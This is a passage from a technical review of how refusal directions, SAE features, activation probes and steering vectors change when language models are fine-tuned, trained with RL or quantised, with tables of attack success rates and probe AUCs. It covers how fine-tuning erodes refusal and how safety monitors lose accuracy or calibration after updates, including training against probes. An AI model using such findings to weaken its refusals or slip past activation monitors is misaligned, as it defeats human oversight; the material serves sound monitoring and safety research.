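The shared part seems to include wording. At step 0, when the weights were still random and the model had learned nothing about harm, the directions already separated held-out harmful and harmless prompts with an AUC close to 1. When Maruyama and Pace tested the directions on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones of the same structure, the AUC at step 0 was near chance. So the directions in these heat maps partly reflect differences in how the two sets of prompts are written, especially early in training. Repeating the analysis with a different harmless dataset for each category would show how much.

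### The refusal direction during instruction tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction in three chat models while fine-tuning them on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. They trained for ten passes through the data with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small low-rank additions to them. At each checkpoint, they recomputed the direction at every layer as the difference between the mean activations for malicious and benign instructions at the last token.

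The direction drifted in all three models, by far the most in the first epoch and slowly after that. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2 7B, it was largest in the middle layers but also considerable in the deep layers. Du, Fan and colleagues suggest that the direction moves most at the start because the high initial training loss produces large updates.

They then tried to hold the direction in place. Their method, ProCon, records the projection of each activation onto the original refusal direction r before training and penalises any departure from it:

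α·|r·hₜ − r·h₀|

where h₀ is the activation at the start and hₜ the activation at training step t. The penalty covers every token of the training replies at every layer. In one version α is small (0.1 or 0.2) throughout. In another it is 1 or 2 during a warm-up of several epochs, after which ordinary training follows without any penalty. The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

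| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Small penalty throughout | Strong penalty in warm-up | Warm-up plus 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 63% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 36% | 34% | 18% |

In every setting with a penalty, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. The recomputed refusal directions stayed closer to the originals than under ordinary fine-tuning, particularly in deep layers. Du, Fan and colleagues see this as strong support for their hypothesis that drift is one cause of the lost safety.

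The directions did stay closer empirically, but the penalty does not guarantee this because it constrains only the readings along r. Even if it kept those readings fixed on both malicious and benign prompts, so that the new mean difference v′ satisfied r·v′ = r·v, v′ could still gain a component perpendicular to r. If that component were as long as v, the direction would turn by 45° while every reading along r stayed the same. The penalty also applies to the tokens of mostly benign training replies, whereas the refusal direction comes from the last token of malicious and benign prompts.

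### Drift of a whole refusal subspace

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) builds on the finding that refusal depends on several directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues arranged in a cone. It tracks the subspace spanned by that cone during fine-tuning, mainly using a four-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training method is representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the weights and learns small edits to the activations at chosen layers.

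They recompute the subspace at each checkpoint and measure drift as 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles. They also measure the "alignment" of harmful prompts with the original subspace, which is the cosine between an activation h and its projection Ph. This cosine equals ‖Ph‖/‖h‖, the fraction of the activation's length inside the subspace.

| Training step | Alignment | Subspace drift | Attacks that succeed |
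|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |
| 1,000, with RefusalGuard | 0.84 | 0.11 | 12% |

A drift of 0.31 means that the cosines of the four principal angles average 0.69, so each angle would be 46° if all four were equal. The drift was greatest at layer 16 of the model's 32 layers (0.31, compared with 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24), whereas the refusal direction in the two older Llama models drifted more in deeper layers. The training methods and the objects measured both differ, so I would not expect one layer profile to hold for fine-tuning in general.

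An alignment of 0.91 is oddly high. It implies that four dimensions out of 4,096 contain 83% of the squared length of a harmful prompt's activation, whereas a random four-dimensional subspace would contain 0.1%. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts is usually a much smaller part of an activation, so the subspace probably includes much of what all activations share, such as their mean or the few very large coordinates. A fall in alignment could then come from a shift of all activations, with no special connection to refusal. The same measurement on harmless prompts would settle this. The part of the activations inside the subspace fell to 0.68 of its original length. Combined with the alignment figures, this implies that the part outside nearly doubled while the total length stayed about the same, so the activations did not simply shrink.

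RefusalGuard adds a penalty λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖² on the part of each edit, from h to h̃, that lies inside the original subspace. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the drift from 0.31 to 0.05 and successful attacks from 41% to 7%, but also lowered the score on useful tasks from 0.781 to 0.749. In a harsher test, Asif and Amiri trained on ten harmful examples. Attacks from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded 70.5% of the time after LoRA and 0.85% with RefusalGuard. Because this comparison changes the training method as well as the penalty, the runs with different λ are better evidence of the penalty's effect.

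### Whether drift causes the loss of safety

In both studies, less drift correlates with more refusal. Drift could cause the change in behaviour, the change in behaviour could cause drift, or the amount of training could cause both.

The last possibility is hard to exclude with these data. Any two quantities that grow steadily over a training run will correlate, so six checkpoints of one run are weak evidence about causes. The experiments that penalize movement are stronger evidence because they intervene on it, but the penalty may also slow training in general. Du, Fan and colleagues found that a strong penalty applied throughout training held back performance on the reasoning task. In RefusalGuard, attack success has much the same relationship to drift whether the penalty keeps drift small or training has only just begun. A run with λ = 0.05 ended at a drift of 0.15 with 17% of attacks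 succeeding, and the run without a penalty had nearly the same drift and attack success at step 200. If the model had already learned most of its task by then, stopping early would have worked as well as the penalty, but Asif and Amiri give no task score for that checkpoint.

Neither paper includes a direct control, which would penalise movement along another direction, or in another subspace of the same dimension, with as much variance as the refusal one. If that penalty preserved refusal equally well, the refusal direction would have no special role. A random direction would be too weak a control, because activations vary so little along it that the penalty would have little effect.

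Du, Fan and colleagues also compare their results with SWAT, an earlier method that does not use the refusal direction. It begins by concentrating training on parts of the model that can be changed with little harm to safety. On Llama 2, SWAT lowered attack success to 28%, about the same as the small penalty. On Llama 3, it lowered attack success to 31%, compared with 63% for the small penalty and 38% for the warm-up. If measurements showed that the refusal direction drifts as far under SWAT as under ordinary tuning, that would mean safety can survive the drift. The safety examples also make the last column of the table harder to interpret, because on Llama 2 they cut attack success from 61% to 35% without any penalty.

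Drift may also be a consequence of lost refusal. The difference of means behind the refusal direction includes at least the model's preparation to refuse and its representation of the topic. Suppose these lie along perpendicular axes and the difference is (2, 1). If fine-tuning makes the model prepare to refuse much less, the difference becomes (0.5, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.8, so the direction appears to have turned by 37°, although neither axis has moved and the later layers still respond to the first axis exactly as before. This effect should appear mainly in deep layers, where the model is closer to producing its reply, and the two Llama models drifted most in those layers.

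A model's behaviour does not always change with the direction. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a model's weights, and fine-tuning then restored much of the model's refusal but almost none of the direction. A large turn is also not in itself a sign of damage, since the harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 turned most at the stage that made the base model into a chat model.

The two papers show that limiting movement near the refusal direction is one effective way to keep a model safe during fine-tuning, but I don't think they show that drift makes it unsafe. A convincing test would be to restore only the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the original direction or subspace, check whether the model refuses again, and compare the result with restoring a matched control subspace.

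### Supervised fine-tuning through a fixed dictionary

Several researchers have used SAEs to track many features at once instead of one chosen direction. If they trained a new SAE on every checkpoint, differences between the SAEs would reflect both changes in the model and the seed dependence described in the previous section, so they keep one dictionary fixed or fit one to several models jointly.

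Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed the activations through public SAEs trained on the original model. For each token, he measured the cosine similarity between the activations before and after training, both for the model's own activations and for the SAE's feature activations. The table gives the averages at the end of training, using an SAE with 262,144 features.

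| Task (training examples) | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems (2,000) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (2,000) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

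Chopra thinks the gap between the two measures reflects divergence that doesn't show up in the raw activations. This reading has some merit, because the raw cosine can stay high even when what distinguishes one token from another changes completely. Suppose an activation has a part of length 5 that is the same for every token and a perpendicular part of length 1 that is specific to this token. Replacing the specific part with an unrelated one of the same length leaves a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96.

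The SAE cosines may instead overstate the change, because in a JumpReLU SAE a tiny change in the activation can push a feature across its threshold and switch it on or off. Interpreting the value of 0.557 would require measuring how far the same SAE's features diverge when a random vector of the same length as the training-induced change is added to each activation. Both measures also compare single activations with their old positions, as in the first column of the table of three changes, so a uniform shift would lower them without rotating any difference-of-means direction.

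Chopra also removed the uniform shift by subtracting the average change from each token's change, then computed the principal components of the remainder. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest share for any direction he singled out was between 17% and 33%. Fine-tuning therefore moved tokens by different amounts along nearly the same line early in the network, but the changes were more varied later. He also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than the other tasks do. The cosines don't support this, because at layer 7 refusal training changed both the activations and the SAE features slightly less than arithmetic training did.

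### Supervised and reinforcement learning compared

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers, reinforcing those that earn a reward, for instance for a correct final number. One might expect this to disturb the model less than SFT, which trains it to imitate someone else's text word by word.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made the comparison under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, once with SFT and once with RL. They then fitted a crosscoder, an SAE that reads the activations of two models together and describes both with one set of features. Each feature has a single activation strength but a separate decoder vector for each model, d_O for the original and d_T for the trained one. The score

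‖d_T‖₁ / (‖d_O‖₁ + ‖d_T‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, is 0.5 for a feature that contributes equally to both models, close to 1 for one found only in the trained model and close to 0 for one that training has eliminated.

Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many above 0.8 and a fair number near 0, while RL produced very few at either extreme. A crosscoder fitted to all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repetition on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Performance outside mathematics also changed more after SFT. On a test of common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL.

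The score compares the lengths of the two decoder vectors and ignores the angle between them, so a feature whose vector had turned by 90° while keeping its length could still score 0.5. The result therefore means that RL adds and removes fewer features than SFT, but it doesn't show how far the shared features have turned. The cosine between d_O and d_T for each shared feature would measure this. SFT may also have changed the weights more than RL did, even though both used the same data. Comparing checkpoints at which both methods had changed the weights by the same amount would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the amount of weight change.

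Shi and colleagues report that RL was less stable than SFT in one respect. At each of five checkpoints, they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The lists overlapped heavily from early on under SFT, but under RL neighbouring lists had almost nothing in common until near the end of training, which they interpret as continuing reorganisation. However, RL produced hardly any features that were clearly specific to the trained model, so many of the top 50 must have scored barely above the rest, and small fluctuations would be enough to reshuffle the list. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, and separately trained dictionaries usually differ somewhat, but the high overlap under SFT suggests that this was not the main cause of the low overlap under RL.

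Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided separate dictionaries. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its RL checkpoints, then used it unchanged for all 13 of them, covering 600 steps of training on mathematics. For each feature they tracked the average activation at the last token of the prompt. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and formula delimiters, and about 86% of the total strengthening had happened by step 50. The largest change in any feature was also several times greater at layer 27, near the output, than at layer 6. (The paper gives these changes on inconsistent scales in different places, so the trend across layers is more useful than the values.)

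The set of active features changed during RL, even though the average changes were small. The overlap between the sets before and after RL (the number of features in both divided by the number in either) fell steadily from 1 to 0.716, which the paper describes as a turnover of about 28%. If the two sets were equally large, roughly 17% of the original features dropped out and the same number of new ones became active.

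A fixed SAE dictionary cannot directly show a concept's direction rotating, because its own features don't move. If training rotates the direction, the change will appear as some features weakening and others strengthening, or it will fall in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. That part was large here, at 52% of the variance before RL and 54% after. Du, Tang and colleagues also did not have an SFT run to compare against. Their figures can't be compared with Chopra's, which come from a different model, use a different measure and cover every token of the text.

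The evidence that RL moves representations less than SFT therefore comes mainly from the crosscoder comparison. The Olmo 3 results are consistent with that claim, since the harmfulness directions turned sharply during SFT and little afterwards, but SFT also came first, when the model had the most to learn about acting as an assistant. Tsatsos found rotations of 17° to 35° between base models and their distilled successors, but this training was also supervised, and there were no RL-trained counterparts to compare. Shi and colleagues' models would allow a direct test, because each SFT and RL pair shares its starting weights and data. The test would recompute the same refusal or truth direction in the base, SFT and RL versions and compare the angles.

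## Whether an old probe or steering vector still works after an update

One can test whether a probe still works after an update by training it on the old model, applying it to the new model's activations without changing its weights, offset or scaling, and comparing the two AUCs on the same labelled prompts. Two studies from 2026 did this and seem to disagree. One found almost no drop in AUC after extensive retraining, while the other found frequent drops after much lighter fine-tuning.

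### Four base models and their eight successors

For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a logistic probe to detect unsafe requests, then applied it unchanged to two successors. One was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by supervised training of the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. The other was the original developer's chat model. The probe's training prompts came from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and always tested the probe on a group not used to train it.

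The angle in the table is how far the difference of means between safe and unsafe prompts rotates after the update. A "new" probe is one trained on the successor.

| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Distilled: angle | Frozen probe | New probe | Chat: angle | Frozen probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
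| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The AUC of the frozen probes changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction had turned by 17° to 35°. These results rule out a collapse in AUC but not a small loss. With only 450 prompts, the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045. Tsatsos notes that his intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds share most of their training prompts.

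He repeated the test on OR-Bench, with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, none of which he had used for training. The probes did worse on these prompts, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, but the updates again changed the AUCs little (−0.015 to +0.053). A new probe was sometimes clearly better. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the frozen probe scored about 0.755 and a new one 0.815.

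Some of this stability may come from the wording of the prompts, which is the same for every model. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.640, close to the 0.669 of the probe for Llama-3.1-8B. That probe's stability on OR-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a representation of harm survived.

Tsatsos also checked whether the safety direction had turned unusually far. He built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from every possible split of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Distillation turned the safety direction slightly more than any of the 35 group directions in three model families and slightly less than any of them in the fourth.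 The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family. A turn of 30° to 35° therefore seems typical of distillation in these models.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos included checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the base models using only reinforcement learning. The safety direction's cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.999, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these checkpoints out of the main study because the models had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

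### What a rotation should cost

Suppose the successor's activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their means are d′σ apart, so d′ is the class separation in standard deviations. The best probe points from one mean to the other. If a probe instead uses a unit vector w at an angle θ to that line, its scores still have standard deviation σ because the clouds are round, but the mean scores are only d′σ cos θ apart. The probe therefore keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation.

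To turn a separation into an AUC, take the score of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one. This difference is Gaussian with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2σ, so it is positive with probability

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For the distilled Llama-3.1-8B, the new probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. The direction turned by 35.1°, which has a cosine of 0.818, so the frozen probe should keep a separation of 1.71 and have an AUC of 0.886. Tsatsos measured 0.897. The turn should therefore lower the AUC by only about 0.04 compared with a new probe, and 0.02 compared with the old probe on the old model.

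On the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the cosines predicted 82% to 86%. This difference is only suggestive, because the interval for each family extends at least ten percentage points either way, and on the chat models the probes sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less.

A frozen probe can do better than the cosine predicts because its score, w·h + b, does not change when an activation moves at right angles to w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to w, so much of what an update does may not affect the score. Suppose the class difference was v, parallel to w, and an update adds a perpendicular component 0.7 times as long as v. The difference turns by 35°, but its component along w stays the same. If the spread along w is also unchanged, so is the frozen probe's AUC. Only a new probe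 can use the added component. If each class's activations spread equally in all directions, the new probe's separation is 1.22 times the old one, and the frozen probe's unchanged separation is 82% of the new probe's. This may partly explain why new probes did better on all eight successors than the old probes had done on the base models.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the share that a probe keeps is the covariance-weighted cosine described earlier. The angle between the old and new mean differences does not determine this cosine. In an earlier example, an update made the old probe almost useless without changing the direction of the mean difference. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC, but none of his probes failed, so he could hardly have detected one.

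### Quantisation and adapter fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested more kinds of probe and update and got less reassuring results. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts), detecting personal information in a text, and distinguishing XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, which Duan calls "refusal-compliance". Each probe used the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at one of six layers from 4 to 24. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsets of the training data.

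Some of the updates were quantisations, which store a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Others were LoRA adapters, trained to make the model follow instructions, behave safely, or remove personal information from text. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. Duan also tested QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model, but only with safety data. In total, Duan completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and training subset.

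| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells losing at least 0.05 | Cells ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
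| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation was nearly harmless, probably because it is designed to preserve a model's outputs, while fine-tuning is meant to change them. The same cells failed whether or not the adapter was merged, so the losses came from the weight change itself and not from how the adapter was attached.

All the fine-tuning results in the table come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests. The percentages describe these adapters well, but they predict how a new adapter would behave with much less certainty. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with other seeds, and the median change in AUC differed by at most 0.024. The table also can't show that QLoRA is worse than LoRA, because the QLoRA row contains only safety training, after which the harmfulness probes did especially badly, while the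 LoRA rows average over three kinds of training.

The losses depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Median AUC before | Median change | Cells losing at least 0.05 | Same, fine-tuned cells only | Separation lost at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% | 12% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 28–31% | 12% |
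| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% | 8% |

The last two columns are calculated from Duan's figures. A third of each task's cells are quantisations, which account for only 16 of the 768 large losses, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are much higher. The last column converts the median AUCs into separations with the Gaussian formula above. The tasks differ less on this measure, because a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose about 35% of its separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 must lose only 19%. But the privacy probes were clearly the most fragile on both measures.

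Duan suggests two reasons for this. First, whether a text contains an actual phone number or address is a fine detail, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning may easily displace. Second, some of the adapters were trained on texts containing personal information. But training on a behaviour does not necessarily break the matching probe, since the safety adapters did little harm to the refusal-compliance probes.

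In most cases the updated activations still contained the information. Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cells, and the median recovery was 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the frozen probes without new labels, using the kind of mapping the next section covers.

Duan trained predictors to estimate how much a probe's AUC would change after an update, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the type of update, the probe's original AUC and the length of its weight vector. When a whole family of updates was missing from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages, for instance by layer and task. When a model was missing instead, the two were nearly level, at 0.67 and 0.64. The comparison favours the trained predictors a little, because Duan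 chose the best of 16 combinations of method and features but the best of only eight tables. The predictions are good enough for deciding which probes to test first, which is the only use Duan recommends.

### Why the results differ

Both studies found that probes built on the XSTest prompts were stable. The largest losses in Duan's benchmark were on personal information, which Tsatsos did not test. The difference on general harmfulness remains unexplained. About half of Duan's harmfulness cells lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning, whereas Tsatsos's probes lost at most 0.015 on OR-Bench.

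The choice of layer probably doesn't explain why the two results differ. Duan counted each of six layers if the probe's initial AUC there was at least 0.75, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best in the base model. But Tsatsos also applied the base model's difference of means at every layer of every successor, and the largest loss was 0.030.

Token position is a more promising explanation. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, with no chat formatting. Duan used the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model starts its reply, where training on new replies would probably change the activations most. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes carried over between base and post-trained models with little loss at the positions of the text itself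 (at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average), but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Duan's own data also fit this explanation. In a check of 12 cells, probes on the model's replies lost 0.082 and probes on the prompts lost 0.030.

The size of the update can't explain the difference, since distillation on 800,000 examples is a much larger update than training a small adapter. The content of the training might explain it. Two of Duan's three kinds of adapter training were narrow, and narrow training could shift one kind of text relative to others, while broad training shifts all text more evenly. The starting models also differed. Tsatsos went from base models to their successors, and Duan went from chat models to adapted chat models. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time. Running Duan's four probes on Tsatsos's eight successors, at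 both token positions, would be a good start.

### A stable AUC with the wrong threshold

If an update moves every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a monitor's alarm threshold may no longer suit the new scores. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts are Gaussian, with means two standard deviations apart, and the operator has set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceed it.

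| Shift of all scores after the update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up by 1 standard deviation | 9% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Down by 1 standard deviation | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |

Tsatsos's results show a change of this kind. At the default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The share therefore rose by at least 26 percentage points in at least one family, but the AUC on OR-Bench never fell by more than 0.015.

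Changing the prompts can also invalidate a threshold, even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Restoring a chosen false-alarm rate requires only new scores for prompts known to be harmless, but measuring how many harmful prompts the monitor still catches also requires harmful examples.

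A small fall in AUC can come with a large fall in recall, the share of positive examples caught, at the low false-positive rates where monitors operate, and resetting the threshold does not fix this. Duan also measured recall with the threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but recall fell by 0.117. The Gaussian formula predicts nearly the same loss, with recall falling from about 0.75 to 0.62 when AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.969. Individual recall figures are noisy, however, because with around 150 negative examples in a test set, the 1% threshold depends on the one or two that score highest.

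### Probes for facts and beliefs

Studies of other properties also found that transfer depends on the subject. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained linear probes on three base models to predict the models' numerical answers to questions about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. The probes used activations from a neutral sentence that mentioned the subject. Many of these probes, applied unchanged to the chat versions of the models, predicted the chat model's answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They transferred best for countries and often poorly for political figures and invented names. In many of the poor cases, a probe trained on the chat model also did badly, so the update did not necessarily cause the failure. A chat model may also give different answers from its base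 model, in which case a probe that still predicted the base model's answers perfectly would count as a failure.

This ambiguity is more serious when the training is meant to change what a model treats as true. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents that describe an invented company and its AI system as real. Before fine-tuning, they trained a truth probe on 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. On plain statements of this kind, the frozen probe's AUC stayed close to 1 after fine-tuning (0.98 for Qwen3-14B and 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B). On statements about whether various people, places and things exist, it fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen but only from 0.84 to 0.82 in Llama. In Qwen, it fell only to 0.75 when they trained the adapter on the base model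 and then added it to the chat model.

The AUC may have fallen because the model's beliefs changed, not because the probe stopped working. Qwen's own answers gave made-up things an average 6% probability of being real before the training and 60% afterwards. Since the labels describe the world and not the model, a probe that correctly read the new beliefs would also have separated real things from made-up ones less well. One test would be to train a new truth probe on the updated model with the same general statements. If it also failed to separate real things from made-up ones, the change in the model's beliefs would be the more likely cause.

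However, the probe's average reading for real things fell from 76% to 60%, even though the model's answers still gave them a probability above 90%. For made-up things, the reading rose only from 45% to 50%. This pattern could come from a general downward shift in the scores combined with a stronger belief in made-up things, and Nutter and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may change the probe's calibration. More training does not always make the probe worse. After a further round of supervised fine-tuning, the AUC in Qwen was 0.91, higher than before any of the training.

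None of these updates targeted the probe itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when training does target the probe and researchers keep refitting it, the probe's direction can turn by up to about 90°, although a new probe can still detect the property.

### Steering with a direction from an earlier checkpoint

An old probe's output depends only on the activations' component along the probe's direction, but adding an old steering vector pushes the activations along the whole vector, including any part that is now irrelevant. Suppose only the new direction d affects the behaviour and the old direction makes an angle θ with it. Adding the old vector with strength α pushes the activations by α cos θ along d and by α sin θ at right angles to d. Dividing α by cos θ restores the full effect, but the push at right angles to d is still tan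 θ times as large as the push along it.

| Angle between old and new direction | Strength needed | Sideways push relative to useful push |
|---|---|---|
| 17° | 1.05 times | 0.31 |
| 35° | 1.22 times | 0.70 |
| 70° | 2.92 times | 2.75 |

Maruyama and Pace tested this with the harmfulness directions they had computed at different points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. They added directions from six checkpoints, one at a time, to the activations of the final Instruct model, and had a language model label the replies as refusals, compliant answers or incoherent text. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts.

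Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the model incoherent, and rescaling them to a comparable length still did not change refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had predictable but modest effects, and those from the three chat versions had much stronger ones. This is consistent with how the directions changed during training, since they turned most between the base model and supervised fine-tuning and hardly moved afterwards.

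The older directions worked better as probes. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards separated harmful from harmless prompts well at later checkpoints, including the chat models. However, this test was easy because differences in wording were enough to separate the prompts.

The rotation may not be the only reason the chat models' directions steer more strongly, because these directions probably also contain a component that prepares the model to refuse. A direction from pretraining lacks this component, so it may steer refusal less even if it represents harmfulness just as accurately. Measuring a behaviour that the base model already had would avoid this problem.

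### Steering written into the weights

Developers can also build steering into a model's weights, so that nobody has to add a vector each time the model runs. Glass and colleagues did this to make five chat models answer more briefly, then fine-tuned the models to see whether the effect would last. If d is the direction for brevity and W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, the edit is

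W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

The vector dᵀW determines how much of W's output lies along d. The edit multiplies that component by 1 + a and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

Glass and colleagues then trained all the weights, either with supervised fine-tuning on about 262,000 general examples or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that a separate model scores highly. To measure brevity, they asked 300 questions that invite long answers, each with a request to be very brief. The table gives the average reply length in tokens.

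| Model | Original | After the edit | Then supervised fine-tuning | Then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

In SOLAR, the clearest case, supervised fine-tuning returned replies to their original length, but the edit remained in the weights. Glass and colleagues compared the length of dᵀW before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning. In the brevity runs with supervised fine-tuning, training undid at most 0.1% of the change. In their refusal experiment, supervised fine-tuning also brought back much of the behaviour, whereas RLHF raised the average refusal rate only from 0.06 to 0.07. A direct comparison of the weight changes in all 20 runs showed that training reversed at most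 0.79% of any edit.

Behaviour can return in this way because it depends on more than one direction. Suppose the later layers shorten the reply in proportion to h₁ + h₂, where both coordinates start at 1, and the edit raises h₁ to 2. If fine-tuning then lowers h₂ to 0, the sum returns to its original value of 2, although h₁ is still at its edited value. The later layers could also become less sensitive to h₁. Or earlier layers could change z, the input to W, so that the amount written along d, which is dᵀWz, returns to its old value while W stays as edited. Glass and colleagues measured the weights but not the activations along d, so we cannot tell from their results which of these happened.

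The low percentages also reflect how little fine-tuning changes the weights. On average, the change along the steering direction d was only about 1.2% as large as the original weights' component along it, so it could have reversed only a small part of the edit even if all of it had worked against the edit. Training changed the weights about three times as much along d as along a random direction. But where Glass and colleagues could compare this change with the pattern the edit had removed, the two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.071, so little of it restored that pattern.

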